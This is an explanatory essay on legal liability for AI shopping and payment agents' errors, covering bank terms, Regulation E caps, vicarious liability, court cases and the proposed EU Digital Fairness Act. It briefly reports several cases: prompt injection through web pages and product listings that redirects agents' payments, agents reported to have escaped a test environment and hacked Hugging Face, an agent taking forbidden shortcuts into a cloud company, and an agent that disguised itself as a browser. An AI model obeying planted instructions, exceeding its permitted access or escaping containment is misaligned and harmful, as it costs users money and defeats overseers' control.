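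Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that from November 24 the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. Under the new section, quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK", and the bank does not review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them. Customers must cancel an agent's access themselves and keep evidence that they did. These terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation".

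Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) effective from May made customers responsible for all their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend". Citi also changed its terms in November. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that banks were telling customers they were on their own if an agent made a mistake or a hacker took it over.

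The broker Robinhood lets AI agents place orders from separate accounts with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. The user still assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to a XOOMAR blog post that takes the quotation from American Banker. Leaving the loss with the user is easier to defend here, because the user has chosen the most they can lose and can stop the agent at any time.

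Regulators reacted within weeks. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 7 that they were examining banks' policies on liability for AI agents. The next day, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

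### Is software a "person"?

One legal objection to the banks' position is that the delegated-access exception applies when a consumer gives access to a person. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so an AI agent does not qualify.

The objection helps users less than it seems to, because an unauthorized transfer also has to be started by someone other than the consumer. If the agent is only the user's tool, the user started the transfer and the cap on the user's liability doesn't apply. If that other person is the deployer running the agent, the user gave it access, so the exception applies. Either way, the user bears the cost of a misread instruction.

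Users have a better argument when an outsider hijacks the agent. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send $900 to a criminal. The user can argue that the cap should apply because the criminal started the transfer and the user never gave the criminal the login. The bank can reply that the agent started it, using access the user had willingly given it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

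A bank cannot settle this question through its terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so if a hijacked payment is unauthorized under the Act, a clause that treats it as the customer's own does not change the liability cap. The Act also requires the bank to prove in court that a disputed transfer was authorized, which is hard to reconcile with a demand that customers keep evidence of having cancelled an agent's access. Under the official commentary, carelessness such as writing a PIN on a card does not increase a consumer's liability. To remove the cap, a bank has to show that the exception applies, and it cannot do so just by showing that the customer chose an agent carelessly.

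The terms may still leave the loss with customers in practice. A customer who reads that they are responsible may never file a claim, and Wells Fargo's agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and rules out class actions. Few people would go to arbitration over $1,800. Business customers have even less protection, because the Act does not cover their accounts.

### Can users foresee the error?

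The economic case for charging users assumes that they can prevent or limit the loss. A spending limit caps what they can lose, but they usually can't see how the agent interprets an instruction. A limit wouldn't have helped the family in Wagman's example, whose agent booked the wrong weekend within budget. Users could review every booking, but how reliably they do so is covered later, with the evidence on what each party can prevent.

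Goodwin gives an example in which the instruction itself was reasonable. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could have asked for a longer connection, but nobody can list everything a sensible assistant would know. The deployer can test for this mistake across thousands of bookings, while each user would have to think of it alone.

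### The banks' reply

Banks reply that even if users can do little to prevent errors, banks can do less, because they did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, and one executive said banks struggle even to tell agents apart.

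This is a good answer when an agent misreads instructions. A bank that cannot see the words "one part under $200" has no reason to stop a $2,000 order from an ordinary seller, and making it pay would not help it find the error. The answer is weaker where the bank could control access at little cost. Wells Fargo already lets customers give a human delegate a separate login with limited permissions. It could probably offer something similar for agents, and according to Faisal, its new terms allow it to require customers to register them. The answer also doesn't work for a bank's own assistant. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that large US banks are building these assistants while tightening their terms for outside ones.

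The reply also does not show that the user should pay instead. Only users know their unspoken wishes, but the deployer's system receives the instruction and can compare it with the order before payment. In the ten-parts purchase, the deployer had both the $200 limit and the $2,000 total. If the user bears the whole loss, the deployer has little reason to make that comparison, unless users can tell which agents make it and choose those.

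## The case for capping the user's loss and charging the payment firm

US law already puts most of the loss from stolen cards and logins on the bank. A customer who reports the theft promptly pays a small fixed sum, however careless they were, and the bank pays the rest, even if it did nothing wrong. The argument for charging payment firms is that the law should treat an AI agent's errors the same way.

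### How the caps work

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when cash machines and direct deposit were still new. The act and Regulation E limit what a consumer can lose through an unauthorized transfer, and the limit depends on how quickly the consumer reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a Federal Reserve guide for banks, explains the three tiers that apply to a lost or stolen card or login:

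- *Up to $50* if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft.
- *Up to $500* if the customer takes longer. The customer bears up to $50 of what the thief took in those two days, plus whatever the thief took afterwards, if the bank shows that a report in time would have prevented it.
- *No limit on later transfers* if an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and the customer does not report it within 60 days of the bank sending that statement. The lower limits still apply to what the thief took before the 60 days ran out.

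Suppose a thief takes $300 within two business days of the customer learning of the theft and another $400 on day five, and the customer reports it on day seven. The customer bears $50 of the $300 and all of the $400, a total of $450, and the bank bears $250. The customer could have prevented the $400 loss by calling the bank by the end of the second business day, because the bank could then have blocked the card. The customer would have lost $50 and the bank would still have lost $250. The $500 limit keeps the customer's loss from becoming ruinous. If the thief had taken $4,000 on day five, the customer would have borne $500 and the bank $3,800.

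The two days start only when the customer knows about the theft. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, receiving a statement that lists the transfers does not prove that the customer knew.

The 60-day rule is much harder on people who never read their statements. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* repeats the story of a man who found that a pornography website had taken $75 a month from his late mother's bank account for five years, a total of $4,500. The rule would protect a customer against only about the first three payments. An agent that keeps renewing an unwanted subscription could cause the same kind of loss.

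A different law, the Truth in Lending Act, sets a simpler limit for credit cards. According to America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*, the limit is $50 or the value of what the unauthorized user obtained, whichever is less. Reporting late does not raise it. But apparent authority is enough to authorize a credit card charge, while the 1978 act requires actual authority. *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems* (Gillette and Walt, 2008) finds no clear reason for the difference.

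### How a bank must handle a claim

A cap does little for a customer who has to sue to enforce it, so the rules leave most of the work to the bank. As *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains, the customer can report the problem by phone, and the bank must start investigating promptly. The bank cannot wait for a police report or make the customer dispute the charge with the merchant first.

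The bank normally has ten business days to finish its investigation. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, if it puts the disputed money back into the account in the meantime. It may hold back $50 of this provisional credit if it has good reason to believe the transfer was unauthorized. If the bank cannot establish that the customer authorized the payment, it must refund everything above the cap. If it finds that the customer did authorize the payment, it can take the credit back but must explain its findings in writing.

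Carelessness does not reduce the refund, but under the law on checks, according to Facciolo, a customer whose carelessness substantially contributed to a forgery can lose the right to object to it. The customer can then try to shift part of the loss back by proving that the bank was careless too, but this is very hard because a bank only has to be as careful as other banks in the area. If none of them checks for a certain kind of fraud, a bank that ignores it has met the standard.

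A negligence rule for agent errors could have the same weakness. If no bank checked agents' orders, failing to check them would not count as negligent. A bank that has to refund the loss even when it was not negligent has a reason to take more care than its competitors.

### Why the bank pays

The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers studied the new services for Congress and published its final report in 1977. Gygi's *EFTA Coverage of Modern Consumer Wire Transfers* quotes the commission's view that the services raised "a wide range of questions of public policy", including whether customers needed new safeguards. Congress responded with an act whose stated "primary objective" was to give individual consumers rights.

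The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin made the economic argument later, in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). Facciolo summarizes their three principles as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition.

*Loss spreading* reduces what Calabresi called secondary costs, and is a reason to charge the bank. A bank with a million customers can cover a $1,750 loss for less than a fifth of a cent per customer.

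*Loss reduction* favours charging whoever can prevent the loss. If only the bank can prevent it, Cooter and Rubin would make the bank pay all of it. If the customer can help too, they would split the loss and cap the customer's share at a relatively low amount. With a payment card, for example, the customer can look after the card and report its theft, while the bank decides how the card works and how quickly it can be blocked.

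*Loss imposition* concerns the cost of deciding who pays, which Calabresi counted among tertiary costs. A fixed split of the loss keeps this cost low because nobody has to investigate who was careless.

The law professor Ronald Mann gave a similar reason in 2005, which Facciolo also quotes. Mann argued that in systems that depend on technology, better design does the most to reduce losses, and that only the operator can change the design. He doubted that customers needed to bear any of the loss to stay careful, because getting a charge reversed is a nuisance and they can't be sure the bank will refund them. Facciolo replies that this overlooks losses that customers could prevent by reading their statements. The slow-reporting tiers deal with those losses.

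The $50 share probably does less to keep customers alert than it once did. Congress set it in 1978, when $50 was worth roughly $250 in today's money. A customer who receives nine unwanted parts may care more about the trouble of returning them than about losing $50.

### How a cap could reach agent errors

Congress meant the act to cover new technology. Gygi quotes a 2023 court decision that relied on the Senate's report on the original bill. According to that report, a broad definition would give regulators "flexibility in determining whether new or developing electronic services should be covered". The court concluded that the CFPB could apply the act to cryptocurrency transfers.

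Regulators have also broadened the meaning of "unauthorized". Rust (2026) writes in *Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee for the Consumer Federation of America, that almost all electronic theft in 1978 involved stolen cards or PINs. In the 1980s, the Federal Reserve advised that a withdrawal was unauthorized if a robber forced the customer to make it, treating the robber as if he had used a stolen card. By analogy, a criminal who takes control of an agent could be treated as the person who made the payment.

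An agent's honest mistake is harder to fit into the existing act, because the customer gave the agent access and the delegated-access exception then removes the cap on the customer's loss. That exception is in the act itself, so the CFPB probably could not abolish it by regulation.

The customer must also have received no benefit from the payment. Lande (2026), a lawyer who advises banks, shows why this can be hard to decide in the blog post *New Reg E Liability*, using the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card. The customer did not want that many nuggets but did receive them, so they may have benefited from the payment.

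Lande points to another possible route: the act requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. A user could argue that a $2,000 transfer for ten parts was incorrect. The bank would answer that it paid the right merchant exactly what the agent had ordered. The bank's reading seems more natural, since the term fits a bank that sends $600 after receiving an order for $60.

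Covering ordinary agent mistakes would therefore probably take a new law, and the closest model is Rust's proposal on scams. Under current law, a customer tricked into paying a scammer usually bears the loss, because the customer made the payment. Rust argues that the customer consented in form only. He would extend the act to wire transfers and to payments obtained by deception, and split the loss between the sending and receiving banks. The receiving bank holds the scammer's account and is better placed to notice that something is wrong.

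An agent's mistake resembles a scam in one respect, which is that the payment that went through is not the one the customer agreed to. But nobody deceived the customer, and the receiving bank usually serves an honest merchant, so there is little reason to charge it. The deployer is better placed to notice the mistake. Rust's proposal fits hijacked agents much better, because in those cases a criminal receives the money.

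A new right would also need enforcement. Rust reports that about half of complaints to the CFPB led to a refund or a correction in 2024, but fewer than 1% did by mid-December 2025, after the agency had cut back its work. The drop suggests that companies take complaints less seriously when they expect no consequences. The complaints cover many financial products, however, so the figures do not measure how banks treat claims under the 1978 act.

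### The ten-parts purchase under a cap

Suppose Congress applied the debit card rules to any agent payment that broke a limit the user had stated. A claim for the $1,800 loss would go as follows:

1. The user sees the confirmation email on Monday and calls the bank on Tuesday.
2. The bank investigates. If it needs more than ten business days, it credits the account with $1,750 while it finds out what the user asked for.
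3. If the instruction was for one part, the user keeps the $1,750 and bears $50. If the user had asked for ten, the bank takes the money back.

The user still has nine spare parts, so the rule would have to account for their value. If they resell for $600, the net loss is $1,200, of which the user should bear $50 and the bank $1,150. If the rule ignored the resale value, the user would profit from the error. The law could let the bank deduct a reasonable resale price, or require the user to hand over the parts.

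The tiers would also give the user a reason to stop a faulty agent. If the user reads Monday's email but does nothing, and the agent repeats the mistake on day five, the two orders cause a loss of $3,600. The user would bear $500 of it instead of $50.

Applying the cap only when an agent breaks a limit the user stated would exclude many disputes about taste. A user who asked for "a good laptop" and dislikes the one the agent chose would have no claim. A family whose agent booked the wrong weekend would have a claim if they had given the dates. The user who got a one-hour connection would probably have none, because they never mentioned connection times. The cap would cover fewer errors than users might like, but a bank could check claims against a written instruction.

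### What the bank cannot see

The banks' main objection is still that they never receive the user's instruction to the agent. If that keeps a bank from preventing the error, Cooter and Rubin's loss-reduction principle gives little reason to make the bank pay.

Supporters can reply that the caps have never depended on whether the bank could have stopped a particular theft. A bank pays even for thefts that no filter would have caught, which over time gives it a reason to look for better filters. The caps also still spread losses and keep claims inexpensive to resolve.

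This reply is only partly convincing. Cooter and Rubin were comparing the customer with the bank, which controlled the technology. With an agent from outside the bank, much of the relevant technology belongs to the deployer. Refunds from the bank would still protect the user, but they would put pressure on a company that can do little about how the agent interprets an instruction.

The burden of proof makes this worse. A bank that has to show a payment was authorized would need the record of the user's instruction, which only the user and the deployer hold. Without it, the bank would have to pay nearly every claim, including claims from people who had changed their minds. The law could fix this by requiring the user to consent to the record's release and the deployer to produce it or bear the loss.

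### An error is not a theft

According to Benton, the act's list of errors includes a bank's bookkeeping mistakes and a cash machine that pays out the wrong amount. If a customer asks for $100 and the machine dispenses $20, the bank has to correct the error although nobody stole anything. This weakens another objection banks can raise, that the act protects people from criminals, whereas a user's agent was at least trying to do what the user wanted.

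The cash machine, however, is part of the bank's own system, so the comparison suggests that whoever runs the agent should pay. It is a good argument for making a bank pay when its own shopping assistant orders ten parts instead of one, but a poor one for making the bank pay for someone else's agent.

Theft also differs from agent error in who can be made to pay. *An examination of the fraud liability shift*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, assumes that nobody can recover the money from the thief, so one of the innocent parties has to bear the loss. The company behind an agent is usually easy to find, and it has a contract with the user and often a record of what went wrong. The law could therefore make that company pay instead of choosing only between the user and the bank.

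### Payments outside the act

A cap on debit card losses would not help if the agent paid some other way. Facciolo and Gygi describe very different rules for payments that look much the same to a customer:

| Payment method | What a consumer can lose on an unauthorized payment |
|---|---|
| Credit card | Up to $50 |
| Debit card | Up to $50 or $500, with no limit on some later payments |
| Check | Up to the whole amount, if the consumer's carelessness substantially contributed to a forgery |
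| Wire transfer | The whole amount, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure |

Gygi tells the story of Betsy Rich, a Colorado woman who gave her PIN to a caller posing as her bank. The scammers took $10,700 by wire transfer. Rich reported the transfer to her bank 15 minutes after discovering it, but the bank refunded only $1,700. If the scammers had withdrawn the money from a cash machine, her loss would have been limited to $50.

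Agents could make this gap matter more, because they may choose the payment method themselves. In a June 2026 exchange recorded in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, suggested that the payment method might become a side issue once two agents had agreed on a deal. A representative of the institute, which lobbies for large US banks, replied that regulators and Congress should consider what happens when an agent makes an unauthorized payment, but did not say who should pay.

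The cap could push agents towards payment methods it doesn't cover. If card companies raise their fees to pay for refunds, an agent told to find the lowest total price may choose a wire or a cryptocurrency payment to save $2, and the user loses the protection without noticing. Rust expects shopping agents to increase the use of blockchain payments, which could be fast and very cheap but also very risky.

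The cap could apply to the consumer's account instead of the payment method, so that any payment an agent makes from the account has the same protection. Existing law may already allow some of this. In January 2025, a federal court in New York accepted the state attorney general's argument that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act can cover the first step of an online wire transfer, when money moves from the customer's account to the bank. Courts had mostly rejected such claims before. A simpler precaution is to let agents pay only by protected methods unless the user agrees otherwise.

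### Recovering the money from the deployer

Most of these objections weaken if the bank can recover its refunds from the deployer whenever the agent broke a stated limit. The user would still make one claim, to a company they already deal with. Disputing an agent's logs is rarely worth the cost for one $1,800 loss, but a bank with 1,000 similar claims against the same deployer has $1.75 million at stake.

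In the million-task example, letting the payment firm recover its losses from the deployer also helps prevent errors. With a $50 cap on each of the 100 errors, users bear $5,000 and the payment firm bears $195,000. If the firm has no right of recovery, its own best precaution is to hold odd orders, and the total cost of errors and precautions is $180,000. If it can recover its losses, the deployer has a reason to add the confirmation step, and the total falls to $100,000. The firm could instead pay the deployer to add the step, but a right of recovery makes that deal unnecessary.

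In one situation, Regulation E already makes a company other than the bank pay for unauthorized transfers. The CFPB's *§ 1005.14 Electronic fund transfer service provider not holding consumer's account* covers a company that gives consumers its own card or code for reaching their bank accounts without an agreement with the bank. The company must refund losses above the customer's cap and give customers four business days, instead of two, to report a lost or stolen card or code.

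A deployer that issued its own payment code could fall under this rule, but one whose agent only used the customer's bank login would not, because it issued nothing. A company under this rule must also correct the other errors on the act's list, including incorrect transfers, but the rule does not settle whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorized or incorrect. Still, the rule shows that US payment law can make the company that provides the means of access bear the loss, even if another company holds the money.

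The bank can recover its loss only if the deployer can pay. A three-person firm with $50,000 could not repay $195,000, so the bank would lose the other $145,000. Few users could check whether an agent has insurance or a solvent company behind it, but this risk gives the bank a reason to check and to refuse agents that have neither.

The same power could hurt competition. Large banks are already restricting outside agents while building their own, and a duty to refund losses from other companies' mistakes would give them a better excuse to keep those agents out. A law that made banks pay would need to stop them from refusing a deployer that could cover its losses.

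Handling each claim twice also costs money, so Calabresi and Hirschoff sometimes allow a claim only against the better-placed party. If the bank nearly always recovered its refunds from the deployer, charging the deployer directly would be cheaper, at least when the deployer can pay.

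## The case for charging the deployer or the platform

Charging the deployer directly would avoid handling each claim twice. The deployer also makes most of the decisions about how an agent behaves. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions, grants access to tools and accounts, sets the default spending limits and designs the approval screen. It can check its logs to see what the user asked for and what the agent did, and because the logs cover every user's tasks, it can spot recurring mistakes.

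The deployer also profits from each task, sometimes more when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose sellers pay the deployer of a shopping agent a 5% commission. It earns $10 on a $200 order and $100 on the mistaken $2,000 order. Apart from the risk of losing customers, it has no financial reason to fix the fault unless it has to pay the $1,800 loss. IMDA's working group also thought that who benefits might matter when an agent does something nobody anticipated, because the parties that gain most from agents could reasonably carry more of the risk.

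### Employers and their staff

The closest legal model is *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. It has three economic justifications: workers can rarely pay for the harm they do, employers can train them and give them safer tools, and the price of the employer's service then includes the cost of accidents. All three apply to deployers, and the first applies even more strongly because an agent has no money and no job to lose.

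An American case from 1968, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, shows how far the rule reaches. A drunk Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship in a floating drydock, turned some wheels on the drydock's wall. This opened valves that flooded its tanks, and part of the drydock sank. No one had told him to turn the wheels, and it wasn't part of his job. The appeals court still made the government pay, because an employer should answer for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". By this reasoning, the deployer of Alice's agent could be liable for the hack of the cloud company if taking forbidden shortcuts is a characteristic risk of agents.

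The judge in *Bushey*, Henry Friendly, held the government liable because he thought it fair, though he did not think doing so would prevent many accidents. He noted that the drydock's owner could have put locks on the valves, and that making the owner bear the loss might have encouraged it to do so. The case is a reason not to assume that an employer's liability always falls on the cheapest cost avoider.

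The comparison with employers works well when an airline uses an agent to answer passengers, since the agent does a clerk's job. It works less well for a shopping agent, because the user assigns the task and can cancel it. In that case the user looks like the employer, and the deployer looks like an agency that supplies temporary staff. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts have traditionally asked which firm controlled the work that went wrong. The user controls the shopping agent's goal and budget, while the deployer has more control over how the agent interprets them. Under that test, the deployer would pay if the agent misread a quantity, and the user would pay if the agent correctly followed a foolish instruction.

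Vicarious liability also requires that the worker did something wrongful, usually through carelessness, and software cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could ask whether a human assistant would have been careless to do the same thing. An assistant who spent $2,000 on a $200 errand clearly would have been. But under this standard, the deployer would not be vicariously liable for any mistake that a careful person might also make, even if the deployer could have prevented it cheaply.

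Vicarious liability mainly protects outsiders, but the most common agent errors harm a deployer's own customers, who have agreed to the deployer's terms.

### A chatbot's promise

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

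Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

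The result fits the cheapest cost avoider test, because the airline could correct the chatbot once, while thousands of passengers would each have to check its answers against the policy. But *Moffatt* is narrower than many accounts suggest. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, rather than imposing strict liability. The airline had offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked, and a deployer that could show careful testing might win a similar case. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, and the case did not involve a shopping agent that acts for the customer.

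### A vendor in place of a hiring manager

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies software to businesses, instead of the employers that used its screening tools. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

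Workday replied that it only provided software and was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main discrimination claims proceed because US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday work that people used to do, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge distinguished this from software that only applies criteria the employer sets, and saw no good reason to treat a software decision-maker differently from a human one. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Both rulings came early in the case, and neither decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

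The reasoning matters for agent errors because it makes liability depend on what a customer has delegated. Unlike a spreadsheet vendor, a company that sells an agent takes over part of its customer's decision. An outsider harmed by that decision could then sue the company that built the agent, even if another business was using it. But the ruling rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, and no similar statute covers someone whose agent buys the wrong goods.

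### Autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Air Canada seemed to argue. But the law creates no new duty to pay, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In the ten-parts purchase, the deployer could not blame the agent's independence, but it could argue that the user's instruction was ambiguous. If Alice sued over the hack, the deployer could argue that the hack was unforeseeable. AB 316 therefore does not resolve the case that worried IMDA's group, in which everyone took care and the agent did something nobody expected.

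The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a similar position. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that existing law already applies to AI agents and that this was not the time for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson objected to companies describing agents as if they were people to escape blame. He compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan reads as a practical demand for logs of who authorized each task and what limits applied.

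Ferguson used to be more protective of AI companies. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order penalizing Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the commission dropped the order the following year. His tone changed after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By the end of September 2026, the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models for safety. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation covers controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

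Ferguson's tool comparison does not settle who pays for a bad purchase, because the user of a shopping agent also tells the tool what to do. The FTC's legal standard for unfair practices is more helpful. The commission must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test is close to asking whether the company was the cheapest cost avoider. But only the FTC can enforce the standard, so a user who has lost $1,800 cannot sue under it.

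British regulators have also started from existing law. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, announced a joint statement on how current rules apply to personal agents.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

Article 26 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal dated 11 November, would place duties on businesses that offer AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. Those businesses include shops with their own assistants, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants. The proposal would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

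When consumers first used an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- The agent asks for confirmation of some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- The agent concludes contracts without asking.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. The business would also have to send the consumer a lasting record of the choice, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a report in the Czech trade press. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give the price, the seller's identity and other basic information. The law firm Bristows thinks the definition of an automated system may be broad enough to cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

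Under all three settings, a business that is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, would also have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The deployer with the 5% commission would therefore have to ask even a consumer who had chosen full autonomy. CIOtrends reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, sees the disclosure duty as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

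Article 26 would probably help some users recover their losses when an agent makes a mistake, although it does not say who bears the loss. If a user had told the agent to ask before spending more than €200 and it spent €2,000 without asking, the deployer would struggle to show that its control worked. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, which gives access to the remedies for unfair practices. A user who had chosen full autonomy would have a weaker claim, since the agent had no duty to ask.

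That user would still have other consumer rights. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so the user could normally return the nine spare parts. Flights and hotel rooms booked for particular dates are exempt, so the family whose agent chose the wrong weekend could not use this right.

The proposal excludes financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law. In large cross-border cases the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, though fines do not compensate users. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

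### Amazon and its missing sellers

Sometimes the business behind a product has disappeared or cannot pay. American courts have faced this problem when goods from outside sellers on Amazon injured someone, and they have disagreed about whether Amazon is liable.

| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Pennsylvania law, 2019) | A dog collar broke, and the recoiling leash blinded a woman in one eye. Nobody could find the seller. | A federal appeals panel held Amazon liable as a seller. The full court set the ruling aside for a rehearing, and the case settled. |
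| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | A replacement laptop battery from a Hong Kong seller exploded and burned the buyer. Amazon had stored and shipped it. | Amazon could be strictly liable. |
| *Loomis* (California, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire and burned the buyer. The seller, not Amazon, had shipped it. | Amazon could still be strictly liable. |
| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped it. | Amazon was not liable, because it had never owned the remote. |

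Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022) that courts should decide these cases by asking whether the marketplace was the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, rather than who owned the goods. Amazon decides who may sell, receives complaints about products, can remove a listing in minutes and knows how to contact every buyer. It can also require sellers to carry insurance or reimburse it for claims. An injured customer can do none of this, and neither can a court if the seller is abroad and ignores the case. Justice John Wiley made a similar argument in a separate opinion in *Loomis*, predicting that Amazon would find ways to prevent accidents once it knew it would have to pay for them.

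Amazon's later conduct gives this some support, because it shows that a marketplace can use its rules to make sure someone is able to pay. A few months after *Loomis*, Amazon announced that it would itself pay valid claims of up to $1,000 for injury or property damage, and it began enforcing an insurance requirement for larger sellers. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, and it does not show whether products became safer.

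### Platforms that host agents

Sharkey's argument applies fairly well to a store where users obtain agents. Such a store can test agents before listing them, compare complaints across thousands of users and remove an agent that keeps making the same mistake. If it collects the user's payments, it can also hold back some of the money to cover claims.

The three-person firm with $50,000 has no incentive to add the confirmation step, because it goes bankrupt either way. Suppose the store must pay whatever the firm cannot. Leaving aside the firm's income, the store pays $150,000 of the $200,000 loss if there is no confirmation step. If the firm spends $40,000 on the step, losses fall to $60,000, of which the firm can pay its remaining $10,000 and the store pays $50,000. The step saves the store $100,000, so the store has an incentive to make it a condition of listing.

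Agents are harder to inspect than batteries, though. A store can test one battery and learn something about the rest of the batch, but an agent may behave differently on every task and may change overnight when the deployer switches models. The operator of a website that shares free agent software has even less control. The operator earns little or nothing from each download and may not know who is running the agent. If it had to pay for every error, it would probably stop hosting agents.

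US product liability law is also an obstacle because it generally does not cover purely financial losses. The Amazon cases involved burns and other injuries, so a court could accept everything Sharkey says about marketplaces and still reject a claim for $1,800 of unwanted parts. Charging the store for such losses would probably take a new law.

### Platforms that agents visit

The argument is much weaker when an outside agent visits a marketplace to place an order. The marketplace did not choose the agent and never saw the instruction, so it is in much the same position as the bank. It may not even know that the visitor is an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary web browser. A marketplace that had to pay for visiting agents' mistakes would have another reason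 to block them, including agents that compete with its own.

A marketplace controls its own pages, so if a seller hides instructions for agents in a product listing and an agent follows them and overpays, the marketplace is better placed than the user to find and remove the listing. It also designs the checkout and could ask for a second confirmation when a quantity is unusually large. There is a good case for charging the marketplace when it ignores known attacks on its pages, but little when someone else's agent misreads an instruction like "one part".

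### Small deployers and useful products

Many deployers rent a model and cannot change how it was trained. IMDA observes that model developers shape an agent's basic abilities but know little about how customers will use it, while companies further down the chain know how it will be used but are less able to change its underlying behaviour. Charging a small deployer for a fault in the model may therefore seem pointless.

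But a deployer can reduce losses without repairing the model. The confirmation step in the million-task example needs no access to the model, and the deployer can also choose a better model. If errors cost an average of 20 cents a task, a model that halves them is worth up to 10 cents more per task to a deployer that has to pay for them. This gives developers a reason to compete on reliability, but only if deployers can compare models and switch between them. A small firm also has little power to negotiate an indemnity from a large developer, so it would still bear some losses caused by the model.

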